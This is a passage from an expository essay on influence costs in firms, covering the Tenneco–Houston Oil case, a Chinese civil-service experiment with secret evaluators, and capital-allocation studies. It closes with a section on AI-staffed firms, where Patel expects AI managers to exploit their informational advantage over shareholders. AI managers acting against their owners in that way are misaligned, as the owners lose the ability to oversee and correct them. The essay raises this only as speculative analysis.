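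Powell concludes that rules should be more rigid inside firms than between them. Williamson had argued that a boss's order often settles a minor conflict more efficiently than haggling between firms. In Powell's model, putting one person in charge increases lobbying unless the firm also adopts rigid rules to limit it, so the order is efficient only because the firm has accepted some bureaucracy.

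The model also gives a reason for caution in judging firms by their management practices. Powell cites surveys in which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found that firms with practices generally considered bad perform worse. In the table, the firm with strong disagreement uses a closed door and loses 42.6, while the firm with good evidence and mild disagreement keeps an open door and loses only 11.0. Opening the first firm's door without dividing control would raise its loss to 60.5, so an adviser who compared the two firms and blamed the closed door would be mistaken. This defence of seemingly bad practices assumes that managers chose them well. Powell accepts that some firms may be making mistakes, in which case outside advice could help. His model also leaves out the possibility that lobbying makes decisions worse, since whoever decides can subtract the distortion exactly.

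### Tenneco and Houston Oil

Pay can be a reason to keep two firms separate. Powell cites the economists Forbes and Lederman, who argued that the main obstacle to mergers between major American airlines and regional carriers is that the lower-paid regional staff would lobby for higher pay. When the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals Corporation in late 1980, the acquired firm's staff were the better paid.

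Milgrom and Roberts used Tenneco's purchase of Houston as their main illustration. Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, had decided to run Houston as an independent subsidiary. Within a year it had lost 34 percent of Houston's management, 25 percent of its explorationists (the staff who look for oil and gas) and 19 percent of its production people, and could no longer keep Houston as a separate unit. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to "ensure internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everyone.

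Under Tenneco, Houston's chief became a division head with a boss, which created new reasons to lobby. An older division could demand that Houston buy its supplies from within the group. Houston's managers had to be ready to explain why their people should earn more than others and why vacancies should go to insiders. Before the merger, nobody at Tenneco could change Houston's pay, so Houston did not have to defend it there.

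Milgrom and Roberts offered two explanations for what went wrong with pay, and thought the failure most likely came from a combination of them. The first is mistaken judgement. Tenneco's executives may have seen a chance to save money on generous salaries and disbelieved Houston's warnings that this would be disastrous. The second is influence activities. Employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have coveted Houston's pay, which made it difficult to keep an exception for Houston. Even the first explanation may involve influence indirectly, because bosses learn to discount warnings from people who want to keep their bonuses.

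Envy is a rival explanation that doesn't depend on lobbying. Nickerson and Zenger (2008), in *Envy, comparison costs, and the economic theory of the firm*, attribute failures inside firms to the costs of employees comparing themselves with one another. A Tenneco geologist might not care what an unrelated company pays its geologists, but resent the same salaries once Tenneco owns that company. He may then work less or leave, even if he never asks for a raise. *Incentives, Social Comparison Costs, and the Proximity of Envy's Object* argues that the costly reaction is larger when the people one envies are closer socially, geographically or organizationally. A merger brings the two companies' employees closer organizationally.

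The two explanations differ on whether a binding promise would have helped. Suppose Tenneco had signed a contract that made it impossible to change Houston's pay for ten years. If lobbying was the problem, most of it should have stopped, because nobody could have gained from it. If envy was the problem, the contract would have prolonged the resentment, and only keeping the firms apart would have helped. The two can also combine, when envious employees press for equal pay and a boss with the power to grant it gives in.

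Later research supports the idea that pay comparisons matter in large firms. *Pay Harmony?* (2017) examined 14 years of division managers' pay in large firms with several businesses, and found patterns consistent with managers comparing their pay with that of their peers and the chief executive. Comparison with peers also appeared to weaken the link between pay and performance. But a firm might narrow pay differences to discourage lobbying as well as to reduce envy, so this pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish the two motives.

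The Tenneco case shows that a company can sincerely plan to leave a subsidiary alone and fail to do so within a year, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. Milgrom and Roberts do not describe any lobbying at Tenneco, and the executive's remark about equity fits either explanation. The departures are also hard to interpret, because some people leave after any takeover and there is no similar acquisition to compare with this one. Executives who misjudged what Houston's staff would accept could have caused the same losses without any lobbying or envy.

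Tenneco's later departure from the oil business does not help settle the question either. The company agreed in 1988 to sell nearly all of its oil subsidiary for more than $7.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenneco to Sell Oil Interests for $7.3 Billion*. According to an earlier Los Angeles Times report, *Tenneco to Sell Huge Reserves of Oil and Gas*, the company was selling to reduce debt and, apparently, to avert a takeover.

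## What evidence is there that influence activities do harm?

Economists had a detailed theory of influence activities long before they had much evidence beyond anecdotes like Tenneco's, partly because influence is hard to measure. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) name three obstacles in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. First, people hide their attempts to please a boss because others disapprove of them. Second, even when their behavior is visible, the motive is rarely clear. Daniel may have joined the director's committee to get noticed, or because he thought its work was important. Third, if an office with a lot of lobbying performs badly, the lobbying may be a cause or a symptom. A researcher can tell which only if some outside factor makes some people lobby more than others for reasons unrelated to their work.

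The harm is also hard to estimate because employers rely on a supervisor's judgement mostly in jobs whose results are hard to measure. Those are the jobs in which employees benefit from pleasing the supervisor, and researchers, like employers, have no good measure of output in them.

### The secret evaluator

De Janvry and colleagues got around much of this with an experiment in the Chinese civil service. China hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year to work in rural townships as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Most want a permanent post afterwards, and in the two provinces studied about 40 percent get one. Each of these junior officials has two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader. Both assign work, but only one evaluates her, and she cannot get a permanent post without a satisfactory evaluation. She therefore has good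 reason to work harder on whatever her evaluator assigns. She can also do him personal favors, such as making his tea or collecting his children from school.

In September 2017 the researchers and the two provincial governments changed the system for all 3,785 such officials, who worked in 788 townships. They randomly picked one of each official's two supervisors as the evaluator. Two-thirds of the officials learned at the start who their evaluator was. The rest learned only that a draw at the end of the cycle would decide. Nobody told the supervisors which of them it was. In June 2018 both supervisors rated the official on a scale from 1 to 7, and up to five randomly selected colleagues rated her anonymously, but only the evaluator's rating affected her future.

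A small model explains what secrecy should do. An official has a fixed amount of time, *T*. She can spend it on common work that both supervisors see and value (*X*), on tasks that matter only to supervisor *j* (*x*ⱼ), or on flattering him (*u*ⱼ). His rating of her is

rating by supervisor *j* = *αX* + *x*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ

where *α* is the value he places on common work compared with attention to himself. If she knows he is the evaluator, an hour spent on him adds 1 to the rating that counts. If she knows only that he has an even chance of being the evaluator, the same hour adds ½ on average. An hour of common work adds *α* in both cases, because either supervisor will give her credit for it. Secrecy should therefore shift her time towards common work.

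The model also predicts that officials who know which of their two supervisors is their evaluator will get a better rating from him than from the other, and they did. One supervisor's rating minus the other's was 0.31 points higher when the first was the evaluator than when the second was, a difference De Janvry and colleagues report as 0.24 standard deviations. The 0.31 points is the difference between a gap in one direction and a gap in the other, so the gap for any one official is about half that. The difference appeared across the whole range of scores, so a few extreme ratings do not explain it. Among officials who did not know who their evaluator was, the researchers found no significant gap.

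Colleagues seem to have noticed the influence activities. According to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, the researchers asked colleagues which supervisor would rate the official more favourably. When the official knew who her evaluator was, colleagues picked that supervisor 57 percent of the time, although nobody had told them he was the evaluator.

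Secrecy also improved most measures of how well the officials worked:

| Measure | Average, all officials | Change under secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Colleagues who put her in the top 10 percent | 71% | +7.7 points |
| Colleagues who would recommend her for a permanent post | 87% | +3.5 points |
| Rating by the other supervisor (1 to 7) | 5.11 | +0.22 |
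| Rating by the evaluator (1 to 7) | 5.19 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Monthly pay, all officials | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | 1,852 yuan | +116 yuan (margin of error includes zero) |

The colleagues' ratings are the most useful of these, because colleagues had no say in the promotion and most officials did not expect their colleagues to be asked. Colleagues rated generously, and 71 percent of their answers put the official in the top tenth of the organization. But they were presumably just as generous in both groups, so the comparison still holds. The improvement in the officials' average rating from colleagues is about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges.

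The pay figures don't depend on anyone's opinion. Basic pay is the same for officials of the same type and year within a county, so the extra 49 yuan comes from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. For nurses, who earn about 20 yuan per night shift, the increase would amount to nearly six more shifts a month, but that estimate rests on only 193 nurses and is much less certain than the result for colleagues' ratings.

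### What the officials did differently

Officials who knew their evaluator paid more attention to his tasks. The share of their work that they attributed to a supervisor was 3 percentage points higher if he was the evaluator, and they were 7 points more likely to name one of his tasks as their most important. They also said they had improved more in the parts of the job that he valued. None of these effects appeared when the evaluator's identity was kept secret. The evaluators did not report assigning more tasks than the other supervisors did, which suggests that the officials, rather than the supervisors, changed their behaviour. The effects are modest, and a joint test of all three falls just short of the usual standards of statistical significance.

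De Janvry and colleagues could not observe flattery and are cautious in what they claim about it. Part of their evidence is what officials said about their jobs. On average, 15 percent said the hardest part was their relationship with their supervisors, and secrecy lowered that share by 3 percentage points. Officials under secrecy were also slightly more likely to believe that hard work pays off.

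A better clue is that evaluators rated officials from their own county 0.19 points higher, but only if the official knew who was evaluating her. If evaluators just favoured people from home, they would also have done so when their identity was secret. More likely, an official finds it easier to win over someone from her own county once she knows his opinion counts.

It matters a great deal how much flattery there was. The model counts an hour on one supervisor's tasks as worth just as much to the organization as an hour of common work. Total useful work is therefore

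*X* + *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *T* − (*u*₁ + *u*₂)

and it rises only if flattery falls. If officials merely moved time from the evaluator's tasks to common ones, the organization would gain nothing, yet their ratings could still improve, because colleagues see the common work and both supervisors value it. The experiment is thus strong evidence that people change what they do when they know who will judge them. It is weaker evidence of how much the organization loses. The governments' own worry was that pleasing an evaluator crowds out more important tasks. If they were right, the shift towards his tasks is a loss even without any flattery.

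### Could something else explain the ratings?

About a third of the supervisors whose role the officials knew learned of it themselves before giving their ratings. Knowing could have made them more supportive or more demanding, but evaluators who knew did not supervise differently, and the gap between the two supervisors was almost the same whether or not the evaluator knew. Evaluators also heard no more about the official's performance than the other supervisors did, from her or from anyone else.

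Secrecy could also have led officials to flatter both supervisors, which would raise the average supervisor's rating without any improvement in the work, but that would not explain why colleagues were more impressed or why bonuses rose. There is also no sign that officials tried to win over their colleagues instead. Secrecy did not change how many officials found relations with colleagues difficult, and it did not make colleagues from an official's own county more favourable to her.

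An official might also give up if she learns that a hostile supervisor will evaluate her. The researchers had asked all the officials beforehand which supervisor they would prefer. Officials who didn't know who would evaluate them outperformed even those who knew they had the evaluator they wanted, by a similar margin.

A quarter of the officials dropped out of the study before the final survey, mostly because they or their supervisors had changed jobs. Secrecy did not affect the dropout rate. The main results also held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that different kinds of people had left each group, though the estimates for pay became less precise.

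These checks make it hard to explain the results without influence activities. It is less clear how far the results extend to other workplaces, because the officials were at the start of their careers, had an unusually valuable prize at stake, and had two supervisors who knew much the same about their work. De Janvry and colleagues point out that secrecy may not help if one supervisor is a better judge and the organization can reliably choose that supervisor.

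The experiment also provides little evidence on whether influence leads to worse decisions. Each additional point in the evaluator's rating raised an official's chance of a permanent post by about 7 percentage points, while the other supervisor's rating had no detectable effect. But secrecy had no significant effect on how many officials got permanent posts. There was only weak evidence that it helped graduates of four-year colleges, which is not enough to show that flattery had been getting the wrong people promoted.

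### Who gets the capital?

Studies of how companies divide their investment budgets come closer to measuring bad decisions. Headquarters collects the cash its divisions earn and redistributes it, and most division managers want more of it. If lobbying distorts the allocation, we would expect influential managers to get money even when other divisions have better uses for it.

Tobin's Q compares the market value of a business with the cost of replacing its assets. How closely a firm's investment follows Tobin's Q is, on its own, a poor test for lobbying, because internal politics can make the link too strong or too weak. In the theoretical model in Wulf (2009), *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market*, headquarters receives a precise report that a division manager can distort, and it also sees Tobin's Q, a noisy public signal that nobody can distort. Headquarters may commit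 to giving the report less weight than it deserves and Tobin's Q more, much as the boss in the worked example did best by committing to a lower weight on the division's report. Investment can then follow Tobin's Q too closely. In other models of internal politics, headquarters spreads money too evenly, so investment follows Tobin's Q too loosely.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010) studied a single multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. They obtained five years of internal accounts covering the planned and actual investment of its twenty business units. They also collected information on the 43 people who ran those units during that time, including their careers at the firm, their networking and their similarities to the chief executive, and used it to build six indices of power and connections.

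During those years, headquarters received eight large sums from selling its stakes in other companies, mostly in unrelated lines of business. On average, each was worth about two and a half times what the conglomerate invested in a year. The units had submitted their budgets without knowing this money would come. If those budgets reflected each unit's real opportunities, a windfall should have given powerful managers no special reason to invest more. In quarters with a windfall, investment rose by about 40 percent on average, and the more powerful managers increased theirs by about 40 percent more than their peers did.

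The internal records suggest how they managed it. Units spent less than their approved budgets nearly 85 percent of the time, which Glaser and colleagues take as a sign that managers asked for more than they needed, though some of the underspending could also come from late projects. Large investments needed a second approval during the year, through a shorter and less formal process than the original budgeting. A well-connected manager with unspent budget could therefore ask again when the company had plenty of cash.

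Able managers may both become powerful and deserve more money, so Glaser and colleagues tested whether their indices simply measured ability and concluded that they did not. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), also found that the powerful managers invested too much and that their units performed worse afterwards. This evidence is more persuasive, because better managers or better projects should have produced the opposite result. Still, all of this evidence comes from one company and eight windfalls.

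*Divisional managers and internal capital markets* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2013) used hand-collected data on division managers at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital, and these ties mattered more than seniority or a seat on the board. Where corporate governance was weak, the ties were associated with less efficient investment and lower firm value. But they helped where headquarters found it hard to learn about the divisions in other ways, presumably because the chief executive could get better information from people he or she knew.

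McNeil and Smythe (2009) measured a manager's lobbying power by tenure, time in the position, board membership and whether the manager was one of the firm's top executives. Managers with more lobbying power than their peers had an advantage in competing for capital. Firms in which lobbying power was more unequal were also worth less relative to comparable businesses. The effect of lobbying was weaker where division managers owned shares in the company, as expected if ownership gives them a stake in the whole firm. But the link with value does not show that lobbying caused the lower value, because long-serving managers also have more experience, and a company in decline may have both a low value and a few entrenched executives.

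*Internal capital markets*, a study of a large retail-banking group, measured a local bank's influence by how far its voting rights differed from its share of ownership. The more influential banks received more money from headquarters, but they were also better at avoiding excessive lending when deposits poured in. Looking only at who received the money would have made the extra funding seem wasteful.

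In all of these studies, it is also unclear who started the favouritism. A chief executive may give money to an old friend who never asked for it, which is a misuse of authority and not an influence cost. The civil-service experiment could separate lobbying from this kind of favouritism because secrecy changed only what the official knew, not the evaluator's own preferences. None of the studies of capital has a comparable test. They show that connected managers often get more money, and sometimes that the company suffers for it, but not how much of the damage comes from lobbying.

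Firms may adjust their rules to limit influence activities, which makes the damage harder to see. Wulf (2002), in *Internal capital markets and firm-level compensation incentives for division managers*, found that firms that tied division managers' pay more closely to the performance of the whole firm gave them weaker incentives through the investment budget. Firms could be choosing pay and budgeting rules together to keep managers from competing too hard for capital, which would fit this finding. But firms whose divisions depend on one another may choose both policies for other reasons.

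### The total cost and the effect of size

None of these studies estimates the total harm that influence activities do to an organization. The experiment compares two ways of evaluating officials, who could still lobby under both. An official who pleased both supervisors equally would leave no gap between their ratings. The 2.3 percent difference in pay measures some additional work that earned a bonus, not the harm that influence does to the townships. A full estimate would also have to include the losses from rules that exist only to prevent lobbying, and comparing people who work under the same rules cannot reveal those losses.

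Stock prices don't isolate the harm done by internal politics. Investors valued the conglomerate that Glaser and colleagues studied at about 15 percent less than they would have expected its businesses to be worth separately. Internal politics could account for most of that discount or almost none, because the discount also reflects every other drawback of combining different businesses and any weakness those businesses already had.

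There is also no direct test of whether influence costs rise with an organization's size, the claim that matters most for Coase's question. If these costs stayed the same for each employee, they would make large firms less pleasant without limiting their growth. Glaser and colleagues cite work by Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, who found that firms with more diverse divisions put more money into units with poor opportunities, but a firm's diversity can vary independently of its size. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, published in 2024, doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that divisions lobby and models investment in a firm with exactly two of them.

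The civil-service experiment cannot show whether influence activities do more harm in larger organizations. About 84 percent of its work units had only one of these junior officials, so most of the officials had no rival of their own kind in the office, and all of them had just two supervisors to please. Testing the effect of size would require repeating the experiment in organizations with different numbers of rivals and layers of management, to see whether secrecy makes a bigger difference in the larger ones.

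## Does dividing authority remove politics or move it?

Milgrom and Roberts traced influence costs to discretionary authority. A critic can accept that lobbying wastes effort and still dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Lobbying may give a boss facts that nobody would otherwise have looked for. People also play politics where they have no common boss, so dividing authority may only change who lobbies whom. And influence costs limit an organization's growth only if they rise as it gets larger.

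### Rival advocates as investigators

Milgrom and Roberts themselves acknowledged that influence activities can help an organization. Ruth leaves out the breakdowns her team caused, but Daniel has good reason to mention them, so a director may learn more from hearing both than from hearing neither.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why an employer might appoint people to argue opposing sides instead of one neutral investigator. Their argument applies when the employer cannot see how hard anyone searched and can reward people only according to the resulting decision. Suppose a firm may raise a price, lower it or leave it alone, and evidence for a rise cancels out evidence for a cut. The firm cannot reward a neutral investigator for "no change", since someone who did no work would produce the same result, so it has to pay him only when the price changes. But once he has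 found evidence for a rise, he will lose his reward if he also finds evidence for a cut, so he stops looking.

In a hypothetical example, searching one side takes work worth 1 and turns up evidence 30 percent of the time. Even if the neutral investigator has to plan both searches before seeing any results, the second search raises his chance of a reward only from 0.30 to 0.42. The reward must therefore be at least 8.3, and at that reward he earns 3.5 on average for work worth 2. If the firm instead hires two advocates and rewards one if the price rises and the other if it falls, each advocate's search raises her chance of winning from 0 to 0.21. A reward of 4.8 is then enough, and together the advocates cost the firm only 2 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to carry out both.

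A boss who listens to no one pays nothing and doesn't change the price. The advocates give her grounds for a change 42 percent of the time, so hiring them is better than listening to no one if a justified change gains the firm more than about 4.8 on average. With the neutral investigator, the gain would have to exceed 8.3. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information itself, and also finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

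The benefit depends on evidence that the boss can check, because an advocate who can make up evidence has no need to search for it. *A Theory of Advocates* suggests that repeated dealings can help, because a biased adviser has less reason to distort advice when the decision maker learns how accurate past advice was. The two sides also need similar resources. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey modelled two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence, and found that when one side's costs rise, it gathers less and the other gathers more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted, making mistakes about 15 percent of the time.

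Rivals may also fail to check each other on some issues. If both maintenance teams have been skipping a safety inspection, neither Ruth nor Daniel will bring it up. Lefebvre and Martimort show that interest groups can end up each lobbying on a separate issue, even though they would not choose this arrangement if they could coordinate. The decision maker then hears only one side of each issue.

The case against lobbying therefore still holds, but advocacy is worth allowing when the boss lacks important facts, can verify what people tell her, and hears from opponents on the same question. Ruth's certificate meets none of these conditions very well, because the director learns nothing about the machines from most of the work that went into it. The factory could let the two supervisors argue about which machines to replace and still fill the vacant post by seniority. This would keep much of the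 useful argument while giving them less reason to polish their credentials.

### Lobbying between firms

Separate companies also lobby each other. Powell mentions firms that press a supplier to assign particular staff to their case. Even Milgrom and Roberts wrote that Houston's managers had not faced the costs of internal politics "in the same form" before Tenneco bought the company, so the managers may have faced them in other forms. They also pointed out that a market economy has plenty of central authority, since courts settle disputes, agencies issue permits and legislatures write laws. A division that leaves a conglomerate no longer has to please head office, but it still has a regulator.

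A customer who dislikes a supplier's decisions can often go elsewhere, and then has little reason to lobby to change them. Powell assumes instead that the two parties must keep working together. In such relationships, lobbying continues after control is divided, and the parties also bear the costs of bargaining at arm's length. So when Powell finds that dividing control can reduce the total cost, he is comparing two arrangements that both involve politics.

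### Two divisions and a headquarters

Powell studied the effort people waste on influence, while Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) studied the information that is lost. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, they asked whether two divisions that need to coordinate should report to a headquarters that decides for both, or talk to each other and decide for themselves.

Imagine that a company sells washing machines in two regions. Each division wants a drum size that suits its local customers, but the company saves money on parts if the two sizes are close. Let *θ*₁ be the size that customers in the first region want, measured from the standard size, and let *d*₁ be the size the company makes for them. The first division then loses

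(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

The first term is the loss from a machine that does not suit local customers. The second is the loss from poor coordination, and *δ* measures how much coordination matters. The second division's loss has the same form. Each manager knows only what his own customers want. He gives his own division's results a weight of *λ* and the other's 1 − *λ*, where *λ* lies between ½ (no bias) and 1 (complete selfishness). Headquarters cares equally about both divisions but knows only what the managers tell it through cheap talk.

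Managers exaggerate whether headquarters or the divisions decide. Suppose *δ* is 1, *λ* is 0.9, and customers in the north want a drum 10 litres larger than standard. If headquarters knew this and expected the south to be average, it would add 6 litres in the north and 4 in the south. The northern manager wants more than 6, and would do best if headquarters believed his customers wanted 14.2 litres extra. If the divisions decide for themselves, he worries instead that the southern manager will do too little to match his drum size. He would then like the southern manager to believe his customers wanted 23.9 litres extra.

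If coordination becomes five times as important, headquarters compromises more between the regions. This gives the northern manager more reason to exaggerate to headquarters, and his preferred figure rises from 14.2 to 16.8. But the southern manager now has his own reason to match the north, so the northern manager needs to exaggerate less to him, and his preferred figure for the southern manager falls from 23.9 to 19.3.

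As usual with cheap talk, the managers can convey only ranges. The ranges are narrow near the standard size, where everyone's interests nearly agree, and widen as local tastes become more unusual. The table applies the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to hypothetical values. "Information lost" is the share of the variance in local tastes that the listener cannot learn from the messages. "Extra loss" is the loss beyond what a fully informed headquarters would bear, on a scale where always making the standard machine in both regions gives a loss of 100.

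| Weight on own division (*λ*) | Importance of coordination (*δ*) | Information lost, reporting to headquarters | Information lost, talking to each other | Extra loss, headquarters decides | Extra loss, divisions decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 21.2% | 2.07 | 1.21 |
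| 0.9 | 1 | 9.0% | 16.3% | 5.39 | 7.84 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 11.9% | 13.8% | 6.22 | 7.67 |

In every row, the managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters is neutral and its interests are closer to each manager's than the managers' interests are to each other's. Dividing authority therefore makes communication less honest. It can still lead to better decisions, because a manager who decides for himself uses everything he knows about his own customers, regardless of what he told the other division.

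Alonso and colleagues proved that the divisions should decide for themselves whenever *λ* is between ½ and 17/28, no matter how important coordination is. At 17/28, a manager cares about one and a half times as much about his own division as about the other. With stronger bias, headquarters does better once coordination matters enough, because biased managers conceal more from each other and put too little weight on coordination when they decide.

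With mild bias and a strong need for coordination, the divisions' advantage is only 0.04 on a scale of 100, and it disappears as coordination becomes all-important. The result therefore shows that a need for coordination is not enough to justify a central boss, but not that a firm would lose much by having one.

The result is also weaker when the divisions differ. If one division decides first, it can suit its own customers and leave the other to adjust, which gives the other more reason to exaggerate beforehand. For any given level of bias, centralized decisions are then better once coordination is important enough, but the divisions still do better at any given need for coordination if their bias is small enough. Alonso and colleagues found a similar pattern when one division needs coordination more than the other, or when one is somewhat larger.

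They had no statistical test of the theory, but they offered two company histories that fit it. Before 1918, division managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the company did. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, later set up committees where divisions exchanged information without giving up their authority, and a bonus plan that also rewarded managers for the company's results. He thought the bonus plan mattered almost as much as the committees. In the early 1990s, British Petroleum split its exploration business into nearly 50 largely independent units. It created similar groups for the heads of these units and began to reward and promote them partly for helping other units. Both companies changed how managers communicated and what they gained from cooperating, so the histories can't separate the effects of the two changes.

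The model also assumes that headquarters cannot take a decision back once it has delegated it. Gibbons doubts that this describes real firms, where he regards authority below the top as loaned rather than owned. He mentions case studies of decentralized organizations, including Oticon, that tightened control over their units when circumstances changed. In his example, a parent company promises to let its research lab launch new products, including some that take sales from the parent's own. The parent will keep this promise only while the relationship is worth more than it would gain by blocking a product. If cooperation is worth 2 million dollars a year and the parent discounts the future at 10 percent, it will allow a product that costs it 15 million dollars, but not one that costs it 25 million.

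If a parent company gives a lab freedom but can still step in, the lab has a reason to lobby to keep that freedom, and rival units have a reason to lobby against it. Delegation inside a firm therefore weakens the reasons to lobby the boss but does not remove them. Making the lab a separate company removes the parent's power to interfere, but the lab may then sell products that seriously harm the parent.

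### Does the cost grow with size?

Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reviewed several explanations of the limits to firms, including the 1988 papers by Milgrom and Roberts. They thought the work helped identify the costs of internal organization, but found no argument in it that these costs must increase with size. They noted that Coase had written in 1988 that this was still unexplained.

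Their own explanation starts with teams that produce something together. The manager sees the team's total output, which depends partly on luck, but cannot tell who contributed what, so she sets a target and penalizes the whole team if it falls short. If the target is too low, she will miss people who slack off, and if it is too high, she will often penalize a team in which everyone worked hard.

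One person's slacking reduces total output by the same amount in a large team as in a small one, but chance variation in the total grows with the size of the team. Suppose slacking reduces output by 3 units, each worker's output varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager wants an 80 percent chance of penalizing a team with one slacker. A lone worker who makes a full effort is then penalized 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a hard-working team of four and 71 percent for a hard-working team of 100. In the team of 100, slacking raises the chance of a penalty by only 9 percentage points, so the penalty must be about eight times as heavy as for the lone worker to deter it.

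Rasmusen and Zenger assume that penalties hurt workers more than they benefit the firm, so frequent mistakes are a real loss. They conclude that large teams must either accept less effort and ability or monitor effort and test ability directly. A large firm cannot always avoid the problem by paying small units for their own output, because each unit's output also depends on other units and on management. Nor can it simply replace an overstretched chief executive with a committee, because it may be just as hard to tell which executive failed. Rasmusen and Zenger also report that data from the 1979 Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, are consistent with their theory.

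Milgrom and Roberts's chapter in Alt and Shepsle, published the same year, contains a partial answer, though they did not write it as a reply. They argued that each activity a firm brings inside, as Tenneco did with Houston's activities, lets its central office make more kinds of decisions, and so should increase the costs of discretion.

This argument is a good reason to expect the total cost to rise, but by Coase's reasoning a firm stops growing only if the cost of each added activity also rises. That depends on what people lobby about. If each unit lobbies only about its own affairs, ten units produce ten times the lobbying of one, and the cost per unit stays the same. If every unit can also make claims on every other, the number of possible disputes between units rises from 1 with two units to 45 with ten, or from 0.5 to 4.5 per unit.

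Competition for a common budget falls between these cases. In a standard model of such contests, each unit's chance of winning equals its share of all the lobbying. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of units, *n*, each unit spends a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of its share of the budget on lobbying. This fraction rises at first and then levels off, from half with two units to 90 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100.

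Central discretion can also vary independently of firm size. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledged that some firms with many divisions give their managers considerable autonomy, and that the central offices of early American holding companies did little more than a banker might. They held that an unused power to intervene may still be costly. Even so, a large holding company that rarely intervenes could plausibly suffer less from politics than a small firm whose owner decides everything. Their theory predicts higher costs where central discretion is broader, so it predicts them in larger firms only if discretion spreads as firms grow and the firms do not restrict it.

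Rasmusen and Zenger's explanation may partly explain why influence costs could rise with size: individual results become harder to measure. If large teams cannot rely on pay tied to output, they have to depend more on somebody's judgement of who works hard and who has ability. The Chinese civil-service experiment found that employees change their behaviour to please the person who makes that judgement. If this is why influence costs rise, a large firm that could still measure each employee's contribution would avoid much of the increase.

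## Would AI units with one shared goal have anything to lobby for?

Ruth, Daniel, the Chinese officials and the division managers all stood to gain personally from someone else's decision. In the worked example, this gain is the private stake, *k*. An employer can reduce an employee's stake, for instance by narrowing pay differences, but can hardly eliminate it, because people care about their own careers. Several writers have argued that a company staffed by AI systems could eliminate that stake.

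### A firm without politics

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the broadest version of this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Dai imagined a company staffed entirely by AGIs that try to do what its chief executive wants. He argued that it would have almost none of a human company's internal coordination costs, because it would avoid all those caused by differences in values.

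Dai listed many such costs. The company would not need to monitor or audit its workers. They would not spend effort signalling their quality, as Ruth did with her certificate. No deal would fall through because one side hid what it knew, as happened when the buyer who valued a machine at eighty dollars claimed fifty. He also included principal-agent problems, in which someone acting for another person pursues aims of his own. In the comments on the post, Dai explained that people with different values often cannot ask each other for private information and expect an honest answer. Copies of a single AGI could, because their values would be the same or nearly the same.

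If Dai is right, all three of Milgrom and Roberts's categories of influence costs disappear. Nobody spends effort on swaying the boss, nobody misleads her, and she can drop any seniority rules and limits on access to her that exist only to discourage lobbying.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described such a company in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). His example is Google, run by AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on filtered reports. AI copies of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and review every change to the software. Patel wrote that there would be "no principal-agent problem", because every employee would work only towards the company's profit and have the judgement to see what matters most.

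Patel was only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He also made an exception for shareholders. A goal that the AI managers share only with each other ends lobbying inside the firm, but it does not protect the owners. Patel expected the principal-agent problem between managers and outside shareholders to get worse, because the managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

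In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman had earlier suggested how to produce such workers from brain emulations, which are programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. The operator would save one emulation's state and test copies of it exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting the software, to determine their loyalties. Every new copy of the saved state would start with the same motives. Because experience might change those motives, each copy would work for a limited time before a fresh copy replaced it. Shulman argued that any number of copies could then cooperate without laws to hold them together. He called such a group a superorganism if its members were willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims.

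### Team theory

Economists studied organizations without conflicting interests long before anyone proposed staffing one with AI. Jacob Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) began with them as a particularly simple case, and he and Roy Radner developed the subject in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. For example, *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) considers a manager who allocates resources with full information, while the manager of each process knows only about that process.

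In symbols, let *s* be the state of the world and *y*ᵢ what member *i* knows about it. Each member follows a rule, *d*ᵢ, for turning this knowledge into messages and actions. The team wants the set of rules that maximizes

E[*ω*(*d*₁(*y*₁), …, *d*ₙ(*y*ₙ), *s*)]

where *ω* is the payoff and E means the average over all possible states. The payoff has no subscript because it is the same for every member.

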